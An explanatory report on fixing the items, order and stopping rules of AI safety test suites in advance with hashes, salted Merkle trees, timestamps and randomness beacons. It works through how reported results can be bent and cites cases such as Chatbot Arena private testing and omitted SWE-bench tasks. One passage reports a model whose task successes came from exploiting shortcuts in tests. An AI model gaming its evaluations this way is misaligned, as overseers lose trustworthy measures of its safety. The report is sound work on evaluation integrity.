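# Fixing the items and order of AI safety tests in advance, and proving it

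## What a safety test suite is and how it can be fixed in advance

An AI safety test suite is a set of prompts or tasks that a tester gives an AI model to judge whether it is safe enough to release or keep in use. Each entry, called an item, consists of one prompt or task and a rule for scoring the answer. For example, an item might ask for help breaking into a house, and the model passes if it declines. Testers usually report a single figure computed from the scores of all the items, such as the share of prompts on which the model gave help it should have refused. The model passes or fails the suite depending on which side of a threshold that figure falls.

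Terms vary between organisations. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, publishes a guide for outside testers called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It uses "evaluation" for what many people call a benchmark and this report calls a suite. One attempt at an item is a trial. The guide mostly covers tests of what a model can do and excludes refusal tests, but the same terms work for both.

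A safety test can give reassurance by showing that a model declines a request, as in a refusal test, or that it tries a task and cannot do it, as in a capability test. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the usual reasoning behind capability tests. The tester works out how a model could cause harm, designs simpler tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model can, this triggers some action, such as holding back the release. They argue that many of the assumptions in this reasoning are currently hard to justify, including that the stand-in tasks are good proxies and that the tester has drawn out everything the model can do. Fixing a suite in advance addresses the narrower worry that someone chose the items, or when to stop, after seeing the model's answers, though it does not justify the assumptions above.

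### Developer, evaluator and suite owner

In a safety test, the developer has made the model, the evaluator runs the test, and the suite owner holds the items. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists AI developers, third-party evaluators and deployers (organisations that put a model to use) among those that evaluate AI systems. A developer that writes its own prompts, runs them on its own model and publishes the score fills all three roles, and outsiders must rely on the developer's account of how the score was produced.

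Splitting the roles helps, but it also creates conflicts over secrecy. The developer may not want to share its model. The suite owner may not want to share its items, because the developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident (testers call this contamination). NAAIMES expects outside evaluators to begin with a survey of public suites, which developers can also read. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST opened a programme in 2026 that keeps test data away from models until the test. This secrecy protects the items but prevents the public from inspecting them.

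### Six choices that can bend a result

In this example, a model fails 50 of the 1,000 prompts in a test suite, a failure rate of 5%. Passing requires a failure rate below 3%, so the model fails the test. Each choice below could reverse that result, or help reverse it, without anyone editing an answer.

| Choice | What the reporter does | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Which items count | Drops 21 of the 50 failed items as "unclear" | 29 of 979, or 2.96% |
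| Order | Moves the items most likely to fail to the back | 50 of 1,000, or 5%, if the run finishes |
| When to stop | Ends that reordered run after 500 items, with 14 failures so far | 14 of 500, or 2.8% |
| Pass mark | Raises it from 3% to 6% after seeing the score | 5%, now a pass |
| Model version | Tests a more cautious version than the one on sale | 28 of 1,000, or 2.8% |
| Which run | Runs the suite under several settings and reports the best | 27 of 1,000, or 2.7% |

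The 14, 28 and 27 are invented for illustration. The 21 is calculated as the smallest number of failed items whose removal brings the rate under 3%. Removing them cuts about one item in fifty, which is few enough that it could pass for routine cleanup. Padding the suite with prompts the model handles easily also brings the rate under 3%, but it takes 667 of them.

Evaluators often have good reason to drop test items. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists broken items, such as ambiguous prompts or tasks that nobody could solve, as a standard hazard that evaluators should check for. Exclusions can also lower a model's result. In one example from the playbook, METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI systems can complete, first estimated roughly 13 hours for an OpenAI model. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes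 came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted them. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether exclusions were fair or were made to get a convenient result. This is much easier to judge if the evaluator wrote down a rule for exclusions before the run.

Order has no effect on the count if the evaluator runs all 1,000 prompts, each in a fresh conversation. It matters when a run can end early, or when earlier items remain in the model's context while it answers later ones.

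"Model version" includes the setup in which the model is tested as well as its name. OpenAI asks reports to state the model, its reasoning setting, the tools it could use, the safeguards around it and the harness, which is the software that feeds it prompts, keeps track of its work and retries failed steps. NAAIMES warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, and tells evaluators to also record the provider and the exact version of the test code.

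The last row is the hardest to police, because good practice produces many runs. NAAIMES recommends small debugging runs first, then adjusting prompts and settings on one portion of the items, then a final run on a separate portion that the evaluator has not looked at. It also recommends labeling every log with the kind of run it came from. By the time a final figure exists, there may be a dozen others, and a label added after someone has seen the scores is weak evidence of which run was meant to be final. The evaluator can also choose among figures within a single run if the model gets several trials per item, since counting an item as failed after one bad answer in three gives a different failure rate from requiring two.

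### The tools for fixing a suite

The methods for closing off these choices use a small set of tools from cryptography, most of them decades old.

A **hash function** turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and always gives the same string for the same file. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and everything below depends on that.

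A **commitment** is a published value that fixes hidden data now and lets anyone check the data later. Publishing a file's hash fixes the file, because no other file will match the hash, but it hides the file only from people who cannot guess what is in it. The suite owner therefore adds a **salt**, a string of secret random bytes, and hashes the salt and the data together. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the same construction in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, a paper on pricing training data. They note that the random value hides the data, while the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash binds the owner to it. A commitment can fix results as well as questions. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires computers that check each other's work to commit to their results before revealing them, so that none can copy another's results or revise its own.

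A **Merkle tree** extends this to a long list. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) describes it as a binary tree in which every node above the bottom row is a hash of its children. The value at the top fixes the whole list, and the owner can later prove that one entry is on the list without showing the rest.

None of these carries a date. To get one, the owner needs a **trusted timestamp**, a signed statement from an independent party that a certain hash existed at a certain time. The manual of the encryption toolkit OpenSSL explains that the owner sends only the hash and the timestamping authority attaches the date and time. The authority therefore never sees the items. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) describes the timestamp as evidence that the data existed before a particular time. It shows that a suite is at least that old, but not how many other suites the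 owner had timestamped that week.

A **transparency log** helps with that second matter. It is a public record that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove an existing one unnoticed. The IETF standard defines such logs for the certificates that identify websites, and it provides for proofs that a given entry is in the log and that today's log still contains yesterday's log unchanged. If a suite owner must register every commitment in a log under its own name, anyone can see how many it has made. Without a rule like this, the owner can register several versions and later show only the one that turned out best, a practice called repeated commitment.

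The last tool is a **randomness beacon**, a public service that emits random values on a schedule. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) lists three requirements for a beacon: nobody can predict a value before its scheduled time, anyone can verify it afterwards, and nobody can produce a second valid value for the same slot. NIST runs a prototype that posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. A beacon value can determine which items an auditor sees, provided that the owner committed to the suite before the value came out.

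### Committing to a suite of four items

Suppose a suite owner has four items, each a prompt with its scoring rule. Call them d1 to d4:

1. "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" The model should decline.
2. "Write an email that looks as if it came from my bank." The model should decline.
3. "How can I read my partner's messages without them knowing?" The model should decline.
4. "How do I change the lock on my own front door?" The model should help.

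The owner draws a separate 32-byte salt (s1 to s4) for each of the four items and keeps the salts secret. H stands for SHA-256, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The tree below follows the rule in Laurie's draft of the IETF standard, with each salted item as one entry in the list.

**Salt and hash each item.** This gives the bottom row, the leaves:

- L1 = H(0 ‖ s1 ‖ d1)
- L2 = H(0 ‖ s2 ‖ d2)
- L3 = H(0 ‖ s3 ‖ d3)
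- L4 = H(0 ‖ s4 ‖ d4)

**Combine the hashes in pairs, keeping their order:**

- A = H(1 ‖ L1 ‖ L2)
- B = H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
- T = H(1 ‖ A ‖ B)

**The owner publishes T and the number of items.** T is 64 characters long, however many items the suite has. The owner has T timestamped and keeps the items and salts in a safe place. If the owner loses a salt, they can no longer prove anything about the item it belongs to.

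An auditor may later ask to see one item, such as item 3. The owner hands over the item d3, its salt s3, and two hashes, L4 and A. The auditor computes L3 from d3 and s3, joins L3 with L4 to get B, joins A with B to get a top value, and compares that with the T the owner published. If the two match, d3 was in the suite when the owner published T. It was also in third place, because the auditor put L3 to the left of L4 and B to the right of A. The auditor learns nothing about the wording of the other three items.

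For the suite of 1,000 prompts, an opening of this kind takes at most ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes. Karamuk and colleagues use a simpler method without a tree. The owner hands over the full ordered list of salted hashes, and a single hash fixes the list. The list takes about 67 bytes per item, or about 67 kilobytes for 1,000 prompts, which is easily manageable. A tree becomes worthwhile when suites are very large or openings are frequent.

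Now suppose the owner wants to replace item 3 with an easier prompt, d3′. Its leaf becomes H(0 ‖ s3 ‖ d3′), which differs from L3, so B and T change too. T could stay the same only if two different inputs gave the same hash at some level of the tree, and nobody can find such a pair.

Swapping two items has the same effect. If items 1 and 2 are swapped, the four leaves are unchanged, but A becomes H(1 ‖ L2 ‖ L1), which hashes a different string, so both A and T change. This works only because each step joins the hashes in order. A tree that sorted every pair before hashing would still fix which items are in the suite, but not their order.

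Two small details of the rule close loopholes. First, the rule puts a 0 in front of each leaf and a 1 in front of each higher node. Without these prefixes, the owner could claim that the suite had only two items, the strings L1 ‖ L2 and L3 ‖ L4, and the top value would still match. The items would be gibberish and the count would be wrong, but the proof would check out. Second, when a list does not divide evenly, Laurie's rule splits it at a power of two and duplicates nothing. Xu and colleagues instead duplicate the last hash in a row when the number is odd. Under their method, a suite of three items has the same top value as a suite of four whose last item appears twice, so a failure rate of one in three could become one in four. Publishing the number of items is a simple second safeguard.

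T also changes if the owner leaves the four items unchanged but draws new salts. Two different top values therefore don't show that there are two different suites, and an owner can produce as many valid commitments to one suite as it likes.

### What the salt and the published value protect

If the owner had not used salts, opening item 3 would have revealed L4 as a plain hash of item 4. A developer could then hash a list of likely prompts and look for a match, which would reveal the exact prompt. Safety prompts are short and many are predictable, so this attack is practical. Karamuk and colleagues salted and hashed 100,000 items in 200 milliseconds on a laptop, and at that speed a million guesses take about two seconds. If the owner had published a flat list of unsalted hashes instead of a tree, the developer could have tested its guesses against the entire suite as soon as the list was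 published. Xu and colleagues hash documents into their tree without salts. That may be adequate for long documents that nobody could reproduce exactly, but it would be a mistake for one-line prompts.

With a secret 32-byte salt, the developer would have to guess the salt along with the prompt, and there are 2^256 possible salts. Each item needs its own salt. If all four items shared one, opening item 3 would reveal it, and the developer could start guessing the other prompts.

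A suite committed to in this way is tamper-evident, which is weaker than tamper-proof. The hash cannot stop the owner of the four items from rewriting any of them, deleting the file or giving the evaluator a different set. But an altered item will not match the published T, and anyone who runs the check will see the mismatch. NIST's beacon applies the same idea to its own output. Each value it posts includes the hash of the previous one, so even NIST could not change an old value without detection.

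The evidence depends on two conditions. First, T must be stored where the owner cannot edit it, because an owner who controls both the items and the only copy of T can replace them together. Second, someone must ask the owner to open items, because T does not show that there are real prompts behind it. An owner could commit to a random string, intending to write the item later, and an auditor would discover this only by asking for that item. Karamuk and colleagues therefore advise anyone relying on such an audit to count an item the owner cannot or will not open as failed.

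## How much a result changes when the reporter chooses what to count

Suppose the owner of the 1,000-prompt suite has published no commitment, and the model has already answered every prompt, failing 50 and passing 950. A reporter who now chooses which prompts to count could publish a failure rate of 0% on up to 950 prompts without faking any answers. A rival could also use the same real answers to publish a failure rate of 100% on up to 50 prompts.

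Drawing test prompts at random helps only if the reporter made just one draw. Few readers would trust a suite that the reporter had openly picked by hand, but "we drew 100 prompts at random" sounds more trustworthy even if the reporter made several draws and chose one.

A random draw of 100 prompts contains 5 failures on average. To come in under 3%, it must contain 2 or fewer. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance of exactly k failures is then

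P(k) = C(50, k) × C(950, 100 − k) / C(1000, 100)

and the chance of passing is P(0) + P(1) + P(2) ≈ 0.0045 + 0.0263 + 0.0749 ≈ 0.106, or about 11%. If the reporter makes m independent draws and shows only the best, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.106)^m. With 20 draws, that is about 89%.

| Draws made, with only the best shown | Chance of a pass, 100 prompts per draw (at most 2 failures) | Chance of a pass, 300 prompts per draw (at most 8 failures) |
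|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 43% | 8% |
| 10 | 67% | 15% |
| 20 | 89% | 28% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 56% |

Drawing more prompts each time makes this harder, but extra draws take almost no work because the model's answers to all 1,000 prompts already exist. The reporter could publish the program and the random seed behind the winning draw. A reader who ran the program would get the same 100 prompts and the same score, but couldn't tell that the reporter had tried 19 other seeds.

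### Two demonstrations from 2018

Machine learning researchers studied this problem before anyone was testing chatbots for safety. Two papers from 2018 examine the reporting of results on only some of the available datasets in work on classification methods, which sort data into categories.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes a public collection of datasets that researchers use to compare ways of classifying time series, such as heartbeat recordings. The collection then held 85 datasets, and Dau and colleagues were expanding it to 128. They had noticed that many papers reported results on only some of the datasets, such as 22 or 48, without saying why.

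To show what this could hide, they wrote a mock results section for a method called FQT, or "First Quarter Truncation", which discards the first 25% of each time series and applies the standard baseline to the rest. On each of 20 datasets from the archive, FQT had a lower error rate than the baseline, by between 0.8 and 6.8 percentage points. The numbers were genuine, and anyone could reproduce them.

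Over all 85 datasets, FQT won on 19 and lost or drew on 66, where a win is an improvement of at least one point. On one dataset its error rate was 23 points higher. The 20 datasets in the mock report were therefore the 19 wins plus one where the gain was only 0.8 points.

As a remedy, Dau and colleagues proposed a checklist on which researchers first state whether they tested on all the datasets and, if not, explain why. They are also asked to share their code. The archive had a stricter rule between about 2006 and 2011, when people who wanted access had to pledge informally to test on all the datasets. Some reported on a subset anyway, and Dau and colleagues suspect that some of these people did not cite the archive to avoid drawing attention to the broken pledge. The checklist has the same weakness, since it relies on researchers to describe their own choices truthfully.

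Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, examined whether a false claim could also pass a statistical test. On 66 public datasets, they compared logistic regression, a simple method, with gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. Gradient boosting was better on average. But when they reported only the five datasets that most favoured logistic regression, the standard test gave a p-value of about 0.0026, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If the methods were equally good and nobody had selected the datasets, a result this favourable to logistic regression would occur about 26 times in 10,000.

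Komiyama and Maehara prove that making reporters show more datasets can make the problem of selective reporting worse. The more results a reporter averages, the smaller the average needs to be to count as significant. With 10 results, it must be about 0.52 standard deviations above zero, and with 100, about 0.16. But the effect of selecting the best results doesn't shrink in the same way. Even if there is no real difference between two methods, the best third of a large collection of results will average about 1.1 standard deviations above zero. That is well above both thresholds, and the margin is wider with 100 results.

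They considered a stricter test that assumes the reporter picked the best results available. But that test requires knowing how many datasets the reporter chose from, and it misses many real improvements. They preferred to add an inspector, who draws datasets at random from the same pool after publication and checks whether the published average is suspiciously high compared with them. The reporter must also claim some minimum improvement, so that the gap is large enough to detect. In the logistic regression example, an inspector with five random datasets caught the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials, using a threshold at which the inspector would wrongly accuse an honest reporter about 5% of the time.

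The same idea would work well on the 1,000 prompts. If a reporter claimed 0% failures, an inspector who drew 100 prompts from the full suite would find at least one failure more than 99% of the time. But the inspector needs the full suite and access to the model. Komiyama and Maehara had datasets and methods that anyone could download. When the prompts are secret and the model is private, an outsider can inspect only if the suite owner and the developer both cooperate.

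### Testing many models and publishing one

Reporters can also leave the items alone and select among models. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, uses the votes to score each model. The scores measure voters' preferences and have little to do with safety, but AI companies care a great deal about them.

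*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta was testing its models shortly before it released Llama 4, and it had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. A company could see how each of its private models scored, release the one it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

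Each score depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores is likely to be too high even if the models are equally good. To see this on the live site, the team entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

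LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can still use that noise to raise its rank by entering the same model twice and publishing only the higher score, 1069.

How much a company gains by testing many models is less certain. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and also one of about 50 points from testing 20, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena points out that the size of the gain depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It also says that any company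 may test models before release, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of a model tuned to please Arena voters. LMArena sees no harm in companies using the site to find their best model. That is reasonable if the model on the leaderboard is the one people can use, but with Llama 4 it was not. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the public version as a separate entry.

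LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Its September 2025 policy dropped the ten-model threshold and marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until it has enough new votes. A company can still test several variants and withdraw them, and LMArena shares those results only with that company. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private tests, such as three at a time. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address the unpublished scores, which he thought were the most interesting part of the paper. If LMArena published every score, readers could see whether a score of 1069 came from one attempt or 27, and discount it accordingly.

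The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose a developer has 27 candidate models, each of which would fail 50 of the 1,000 prompts, and tests each one on its own random draw of 100. The chance that at least one passes is about 95%. The developer can release that model and truthfully report its score, although it is no safer than the other 26.

### The 23 missing coding tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a suite of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI no longer uses in its own evaluations. Each task gives a model some code and a description of a problem, and automated tests check the fix the model writes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 74.9%, based on 477 of the 500 tasks.

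OpenAI gives two slightly different explanations for the missing 23 problems. Beneath the main chart, it says that it left out problems whose solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". In a note to the full table of results, it says that the problems "could not run", which describes a technical fault unrelated to GPT-5. The first explanation is more ambiguous. If "solutions" means the known correct fixes, OpenAI had a good reason to exclude the problems, because a test that rejects a correct answer can't show whether a model solved the problem. If it means the model's own solutions, OpenAI was dropping failures. It much more likely means the known fixes, because OpenAI's main announcement of GPT-5 describes the 477 as a fixed subset that it had validated on its own systems, and it had already left out 23 problems when it reported on an earlier model, GPT-4.1.

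GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357 successes. If the 23 omitted tasks count as failures, the score is 357 out of 500, or about 71.5%. If they count as successes, it is about 76.1%. OpenAI counted the omitted tasks as failures in a second figure for GPT-4.1, whose score fell from 54.6% to 52.1%, but gave no such figure beside GPT-5's score in the developer announcement. The omission makes little difference when comparing OpenAI's models with each other, since OpenAI used the same subset for all of them. It matters more when comparing GPT-5 with a rival that ran all 500 tasks, because 3.4 points can easily exceed the gap between two leading models.

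A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced that it had fixed the problem and would now report on all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's score in that release as 72.8%, presumably on the full suite. That would be 364 tasks solved, about 7 more than before. If GPT-5 did equally well on the original 477, it solved about 7 of the 23 restored tasks, far below its usual rate. Scores vary from run to run, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that leaving the tasks out had raised GPT-5's score by about two points.

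Like OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation Epoch AI have left tasks out. According to Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic used 489 of the 500 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI, which runs the suite itself, excludes 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems, for instance because their tests need network access. Scores that the three organisations publish under the name "SWE-bench Verified" can therefore cover different sets of tasks.

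### Selection in safety results

These cases involve classification methods, a popularity contest and coding ability, so we can't use them to estimate how often selection affects safety results. None of them shows a developer removing safety prompts to pass a test.

Coding scores have some bearing on safety, however. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company uses capability measurements to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding suite, are broken.

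Counting tasks that didn't run as failures is cautious when a company is advertising a model's abilities, as OpenAI was when it described treating GPT-4.1's 23 missing coding tasks this way as the conservative choice. But if a developer argues that a model is safe because it is bad at some dangerous task, counting missing tasks as failures makes the model look safer. The cautious choice is then to count them as successes, which for GPT-5's coding score would give 76.1% rather than 71.5%.

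More direct evidence of selection could come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model before release. A developer may change its safety test suite between models. Suppose it retires 200 of the 1,000 prompts, including 30 of the 50 that the old model failed, and replaces them with 200 that the old model would pass. If the developer then tested an identical model under a new name, that model would fail 20 prompts, and the reported failure rate would fall from 5% to 2%.

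Developers can have a good reason to change a suite, because old prompts stop being useful once every model passes them. A harder suite can also make a new model look worse than its predecessor. The developer can easily make the comparison fair by running both models on the new suite, or by reporting both models' scores on the 800 prompts that didn't change. If a system card gives only the new model's score on the new suite, readers can't tell whether a better score comes from a better model or from different questions.

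### Honest and dishonest exclusions

Some items should be excluded. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are invalid, even after expert review. When OpenAI created the suite in 2024, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept only 500. It threw out far more tasks then than the 23 it later omitted for GPT-5. But the review came before GPT-5's release, so nobody could have used it to remove the tasks that GPT-5 failed.

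If the same share of the safety suite's 1,000 prompts were invalid, there would be 50 to 100 invalid prompts, more than enough to hide the 21 exclusions that a dishonest reporter needs.

It is hard to tell from the dropped items alone whether a reporter removed them to improve the result. Someone who excluded 21 prompts without looking at the answers would remove about one failure on average, so a list of 21 exclusions that are all failures looks damning. But broken items are more likely than others to produce failures, because the model fails when a scoring rule rejects good answers or when nobody could complete the task. An honest evaluator's exclusions will therefore also contain many more failures than chance would predict.

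An evaluator can bias the result even while trying to be accurate. Suppose the scoring rules marked 21 good answers as failures and 21 bad answers as passes. If the evaluator corrects all 42 errors, the failure rate stays at 5%. But people tend to check surprising or disappointing results first. If the evaluator rereads only the 50 failures, they will find 21 mistakes, correct them and report 29 failures in 1,000, or 2.9%. Each correction is right, but the reported failure rate is too low, and the model passes. Anyone who reviews failures for scoring errors should therefore also review the passes, or at least a random sample of them.

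Dau and colleagues make a similar point about datasets. They think there are sometimes good reasons to leave some out, and they praise a paper that used only 17 because its method was slow and those datasets were small. When a paper gives no reason, they don't accuse anyone of cheating, but they object that an outsider can't know whether the researchers chose their subset fairly, before computing any results, or afterwards to make a method look good.

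Giving a reason for excluding items helps only partly, because the reporter can also choose the reason after seeing the answers. With 1,000 prompts, some plausible rule, such as "exclude prompts where the user's intent is unclear", will usually happen to remove many failures and few passes. The reporter can also apply a vague rule strictly to failures and loosely to passes. If the prompts are secret, readers can't check the excluded items.

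OpenAI's exclusion of 23 tasks is easier to defend than most because OpenAI published their names. Anyone can run the tasks, check whether the known correct fixes pass, and see how much the score changes. For a secret safety suite, an evaluator could at least publish the number of excluded items and the failure rate with and without them. In the running example, the evaluator would report both 2.96% and 5%, so readers would know that the exclusions decided the outcome. A rule written before the run would help them judge whether the exclusions were fair, but only if it was precise enough that someone else applying it would remove the same items.

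## How the order of items changes a result

The order of items can change a result only when one item affects another or when some items are left out of the result. Order makes no difference if the evaluator runs every prompt in a fresh conversation, scores each answer separately and counts them all.

The order of things inside a single item can also change a result. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, asked GPT-4o which of two answers to a question people would prefer. Swapping the two answers lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.53 to 0.50. The order of the answers is part of the item's text, so a commitment to the item already fixes it.

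### Items that share a prompt or a conversation

The largest order effects come from putting many items in one prompt. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave models 2,000 short texts at once and asked which of two labels, such as positive or negative, was more common. In each of the five tasks, 1,100 items had one label and 900 had the other. The items were easy, because the researchers kept only those that two of the models had labelled correctly one at a time. They then arranged the same 2,000 items in seven patterns, such as with all the majority-label items first, last or in the middle.

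For all fifteen models, accuracy under the best pattern was at least 40 percentage points higher than under the worst. For Gemma 4 26B A4B and Llama 4 Maverick, the gap was about 90 points. Models generally did best when the majority came first, and more than half of them did worst when it was in the middle.

Two of the fifteen results deserve little weight, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 gave no usable answer in about nine runs out of ten. The gaps are also somewhat inflated, because they compare the best and worst of seven patterns, picked afterwards, and most patterns had only 30 runs per model. If each new order scrambled the answers at random, picking patterns this way would produce a gap of 20 to 25 points. But the measured gaps are well above that, and random scrambling would not favour the same pattern in model after model.

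The models' written reasoning suggests a cause. In 72% of the 222 reasoning traces the researchers read from wrong answers, the model had mainly worked through items from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. Telling models to consider every item did not consistently help.

Few safety suites require a single verdict on 2,000 items, but an evaluator might paste hundreds of logged answers into a prompt and ask a model whether the tested system mostly refused. The model's reply could then depend on which answers came first.

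More often, a model answers questions one by one while the earlier ones stay in the conversation. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) put 120 personality questions to models in a single session, in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the five traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo produced stable personality profiles in all three orders. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B did not, especially when the questions were grouped by trait. These models are old. Each trait score also averages about 24 answers, so individual answers may have changed without affecting the profile much.

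A model whose answers are stable when items are reordered can still answer differently when the items share one conversation. The two GPT models changed their answers more than Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B did when the researchers switched from separate conversations to a single session. If the same happened in a safety test, the score would stay about the same in every order but differ from the score the same prompts would get in separate conversations.

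### Model graders that mark many answers at once

Even if an evaluator gives the tested model each prompt separately, order can still affect the result at the grading stage. Many suites use a second AI model as the grader, and evaluators may save money by asking it to grade several answers in one prompt.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, grade the same 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. On two of the tasks, judging harm in social-media comments and marking students' short answers, dividing the items into different random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions. Relabelling the items or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, still changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. The main experiments did not include the big commercial models that evaluators often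 use as graders.

A little of this is rounding noise from the hardware. Running the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel changed 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions. This noise can also affect fresh conversations, but nobody can easily use it to change the results of particular items.

Putting an item in a new batch changes which other items share its prompt, their order, and the item's own position. One remedy is to grade each batch in several orders and take a majority vote. Xie and Alanwar found that 52% to 60% of the changed decisions remained after voting across nine orders. Voting cannot remove the influence of which items share the prompt, and even a small influence can change a borderline verdict.

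On the third task, judging star ratings of reviews, only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed, because few reviews were ambiguous. In a safety suite, order probably matters less for judging outright refusals, which are more like the star ratings, than for judging half-helpful answers, which are more like the items in the harm task.

Suppose reshuffling the batches flips 3% of the 1,000 verdicts in the running example, with flips equally common in both directions. About 15 failures become passes and about 15 passes become failures, so the number of failures typically changes by only about five. A reporter who needs to reduce it by 21 would have to try a great many shuffles. Choosing whether to use batches could help the reporter more, because batching can shift verdicts in one direction. Gemma-4, one of the five small models, flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it graded them one at a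 time and 31% when it graded them in batches.

Using more batches doesn't reproduce the grader's single-item verdicts either. Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict from fifteen random batches and found that it still disagreed with single-item grading on 8.4% to 17.8% of items. Single-item verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batch majority matched the human label in more than half of these disagreements. The advantage of grading items separately is that the reporter can't change a verdict by rearranging the items. Separate grading doesn't have to cost much more, since many providers charge less for instructions that repeat at the start of every prompt.

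Graders can also drift in a long conversation. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a forum comment was appropriate or a piece of code was ready for use. The models answered each question alone and after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. In 15.3% of cases, the model's usual answer after such a history differed from its usual answer in a fresh conversation. Temkit compared each item with itself, so differences between items can't explain the change. Two models showed no significant shift, and one moved away from the answers in its history.

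A follow-up experiment is harder to interpret. Three models judged 21 items in one conversation, first seven clearly good ones, then seven borderline, then seven clearly bad. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by position 14. Temkit attributes the rise to the models' own accumulating answers, but a grader with no memory would also answer "no" more often as the items got worse. Temkit found no significant overall shift between the answers in this sorted order and those the models gave when they judged the same items alone.

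Temkit also mixed good and bad items evenly through the conversation. The rise disappeared, but there was now a significant overall shift towards "no", so mixing the items doesn't make a shared conversation safe. Temkit's simplest recommendation is to use a fresh conversation for every item. An evaluator who can't do that should at least fix the contents and order of each batch before grading starts.

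### Stopping before the end

Order matters if the run can stop early, even when every prompt and every verdict has its own conversation. In the running example, a reporter could place the 50 prompts that the model fails at the end of the list, stop after 950 and report a failure rate of 0%. This requires knowing which prompts the model will fail, but a debugging run or a test of the previous version could reveal most of them.

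Shuffling the list prevents this trick, but not every other trick. The table shows how often the model, which fails 5% of the full suite, would have a failure rate below the 3% pass mark.

| Order and stopping rule | Chance of a reported pass |
|---|---|
| Any order, all 1,000 prompts count | 0% |
| Failures last, stop after 950 | 100% |
| Random order, stop after 100 | 11% |
| Random order, check after every 100 and stop as soon as the rate so far is under 3% | about 13% |
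| Random order, report the best of ten blocks of 100 | about 67% |

The last figure is calculated as if the ten blocks were independent draws. The true chance is slightly higher, because the blocks share 50 failures, so a block with many failures leaves fewer for the others. Reporting the best block is much more effective at producing a good result than stopping at a good moment, because the reporter can discard a bad start.

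The simplest remedy is a fixed-length rule. The evaluator writes down before the run how many prompts will count, then reports on exactly that number. The rule should also cover crashes. If a 1,000-prompt run crashes after prompt 950, the evaluator either resumes it or, in a refusal test, counts the remaining 50 as failures.

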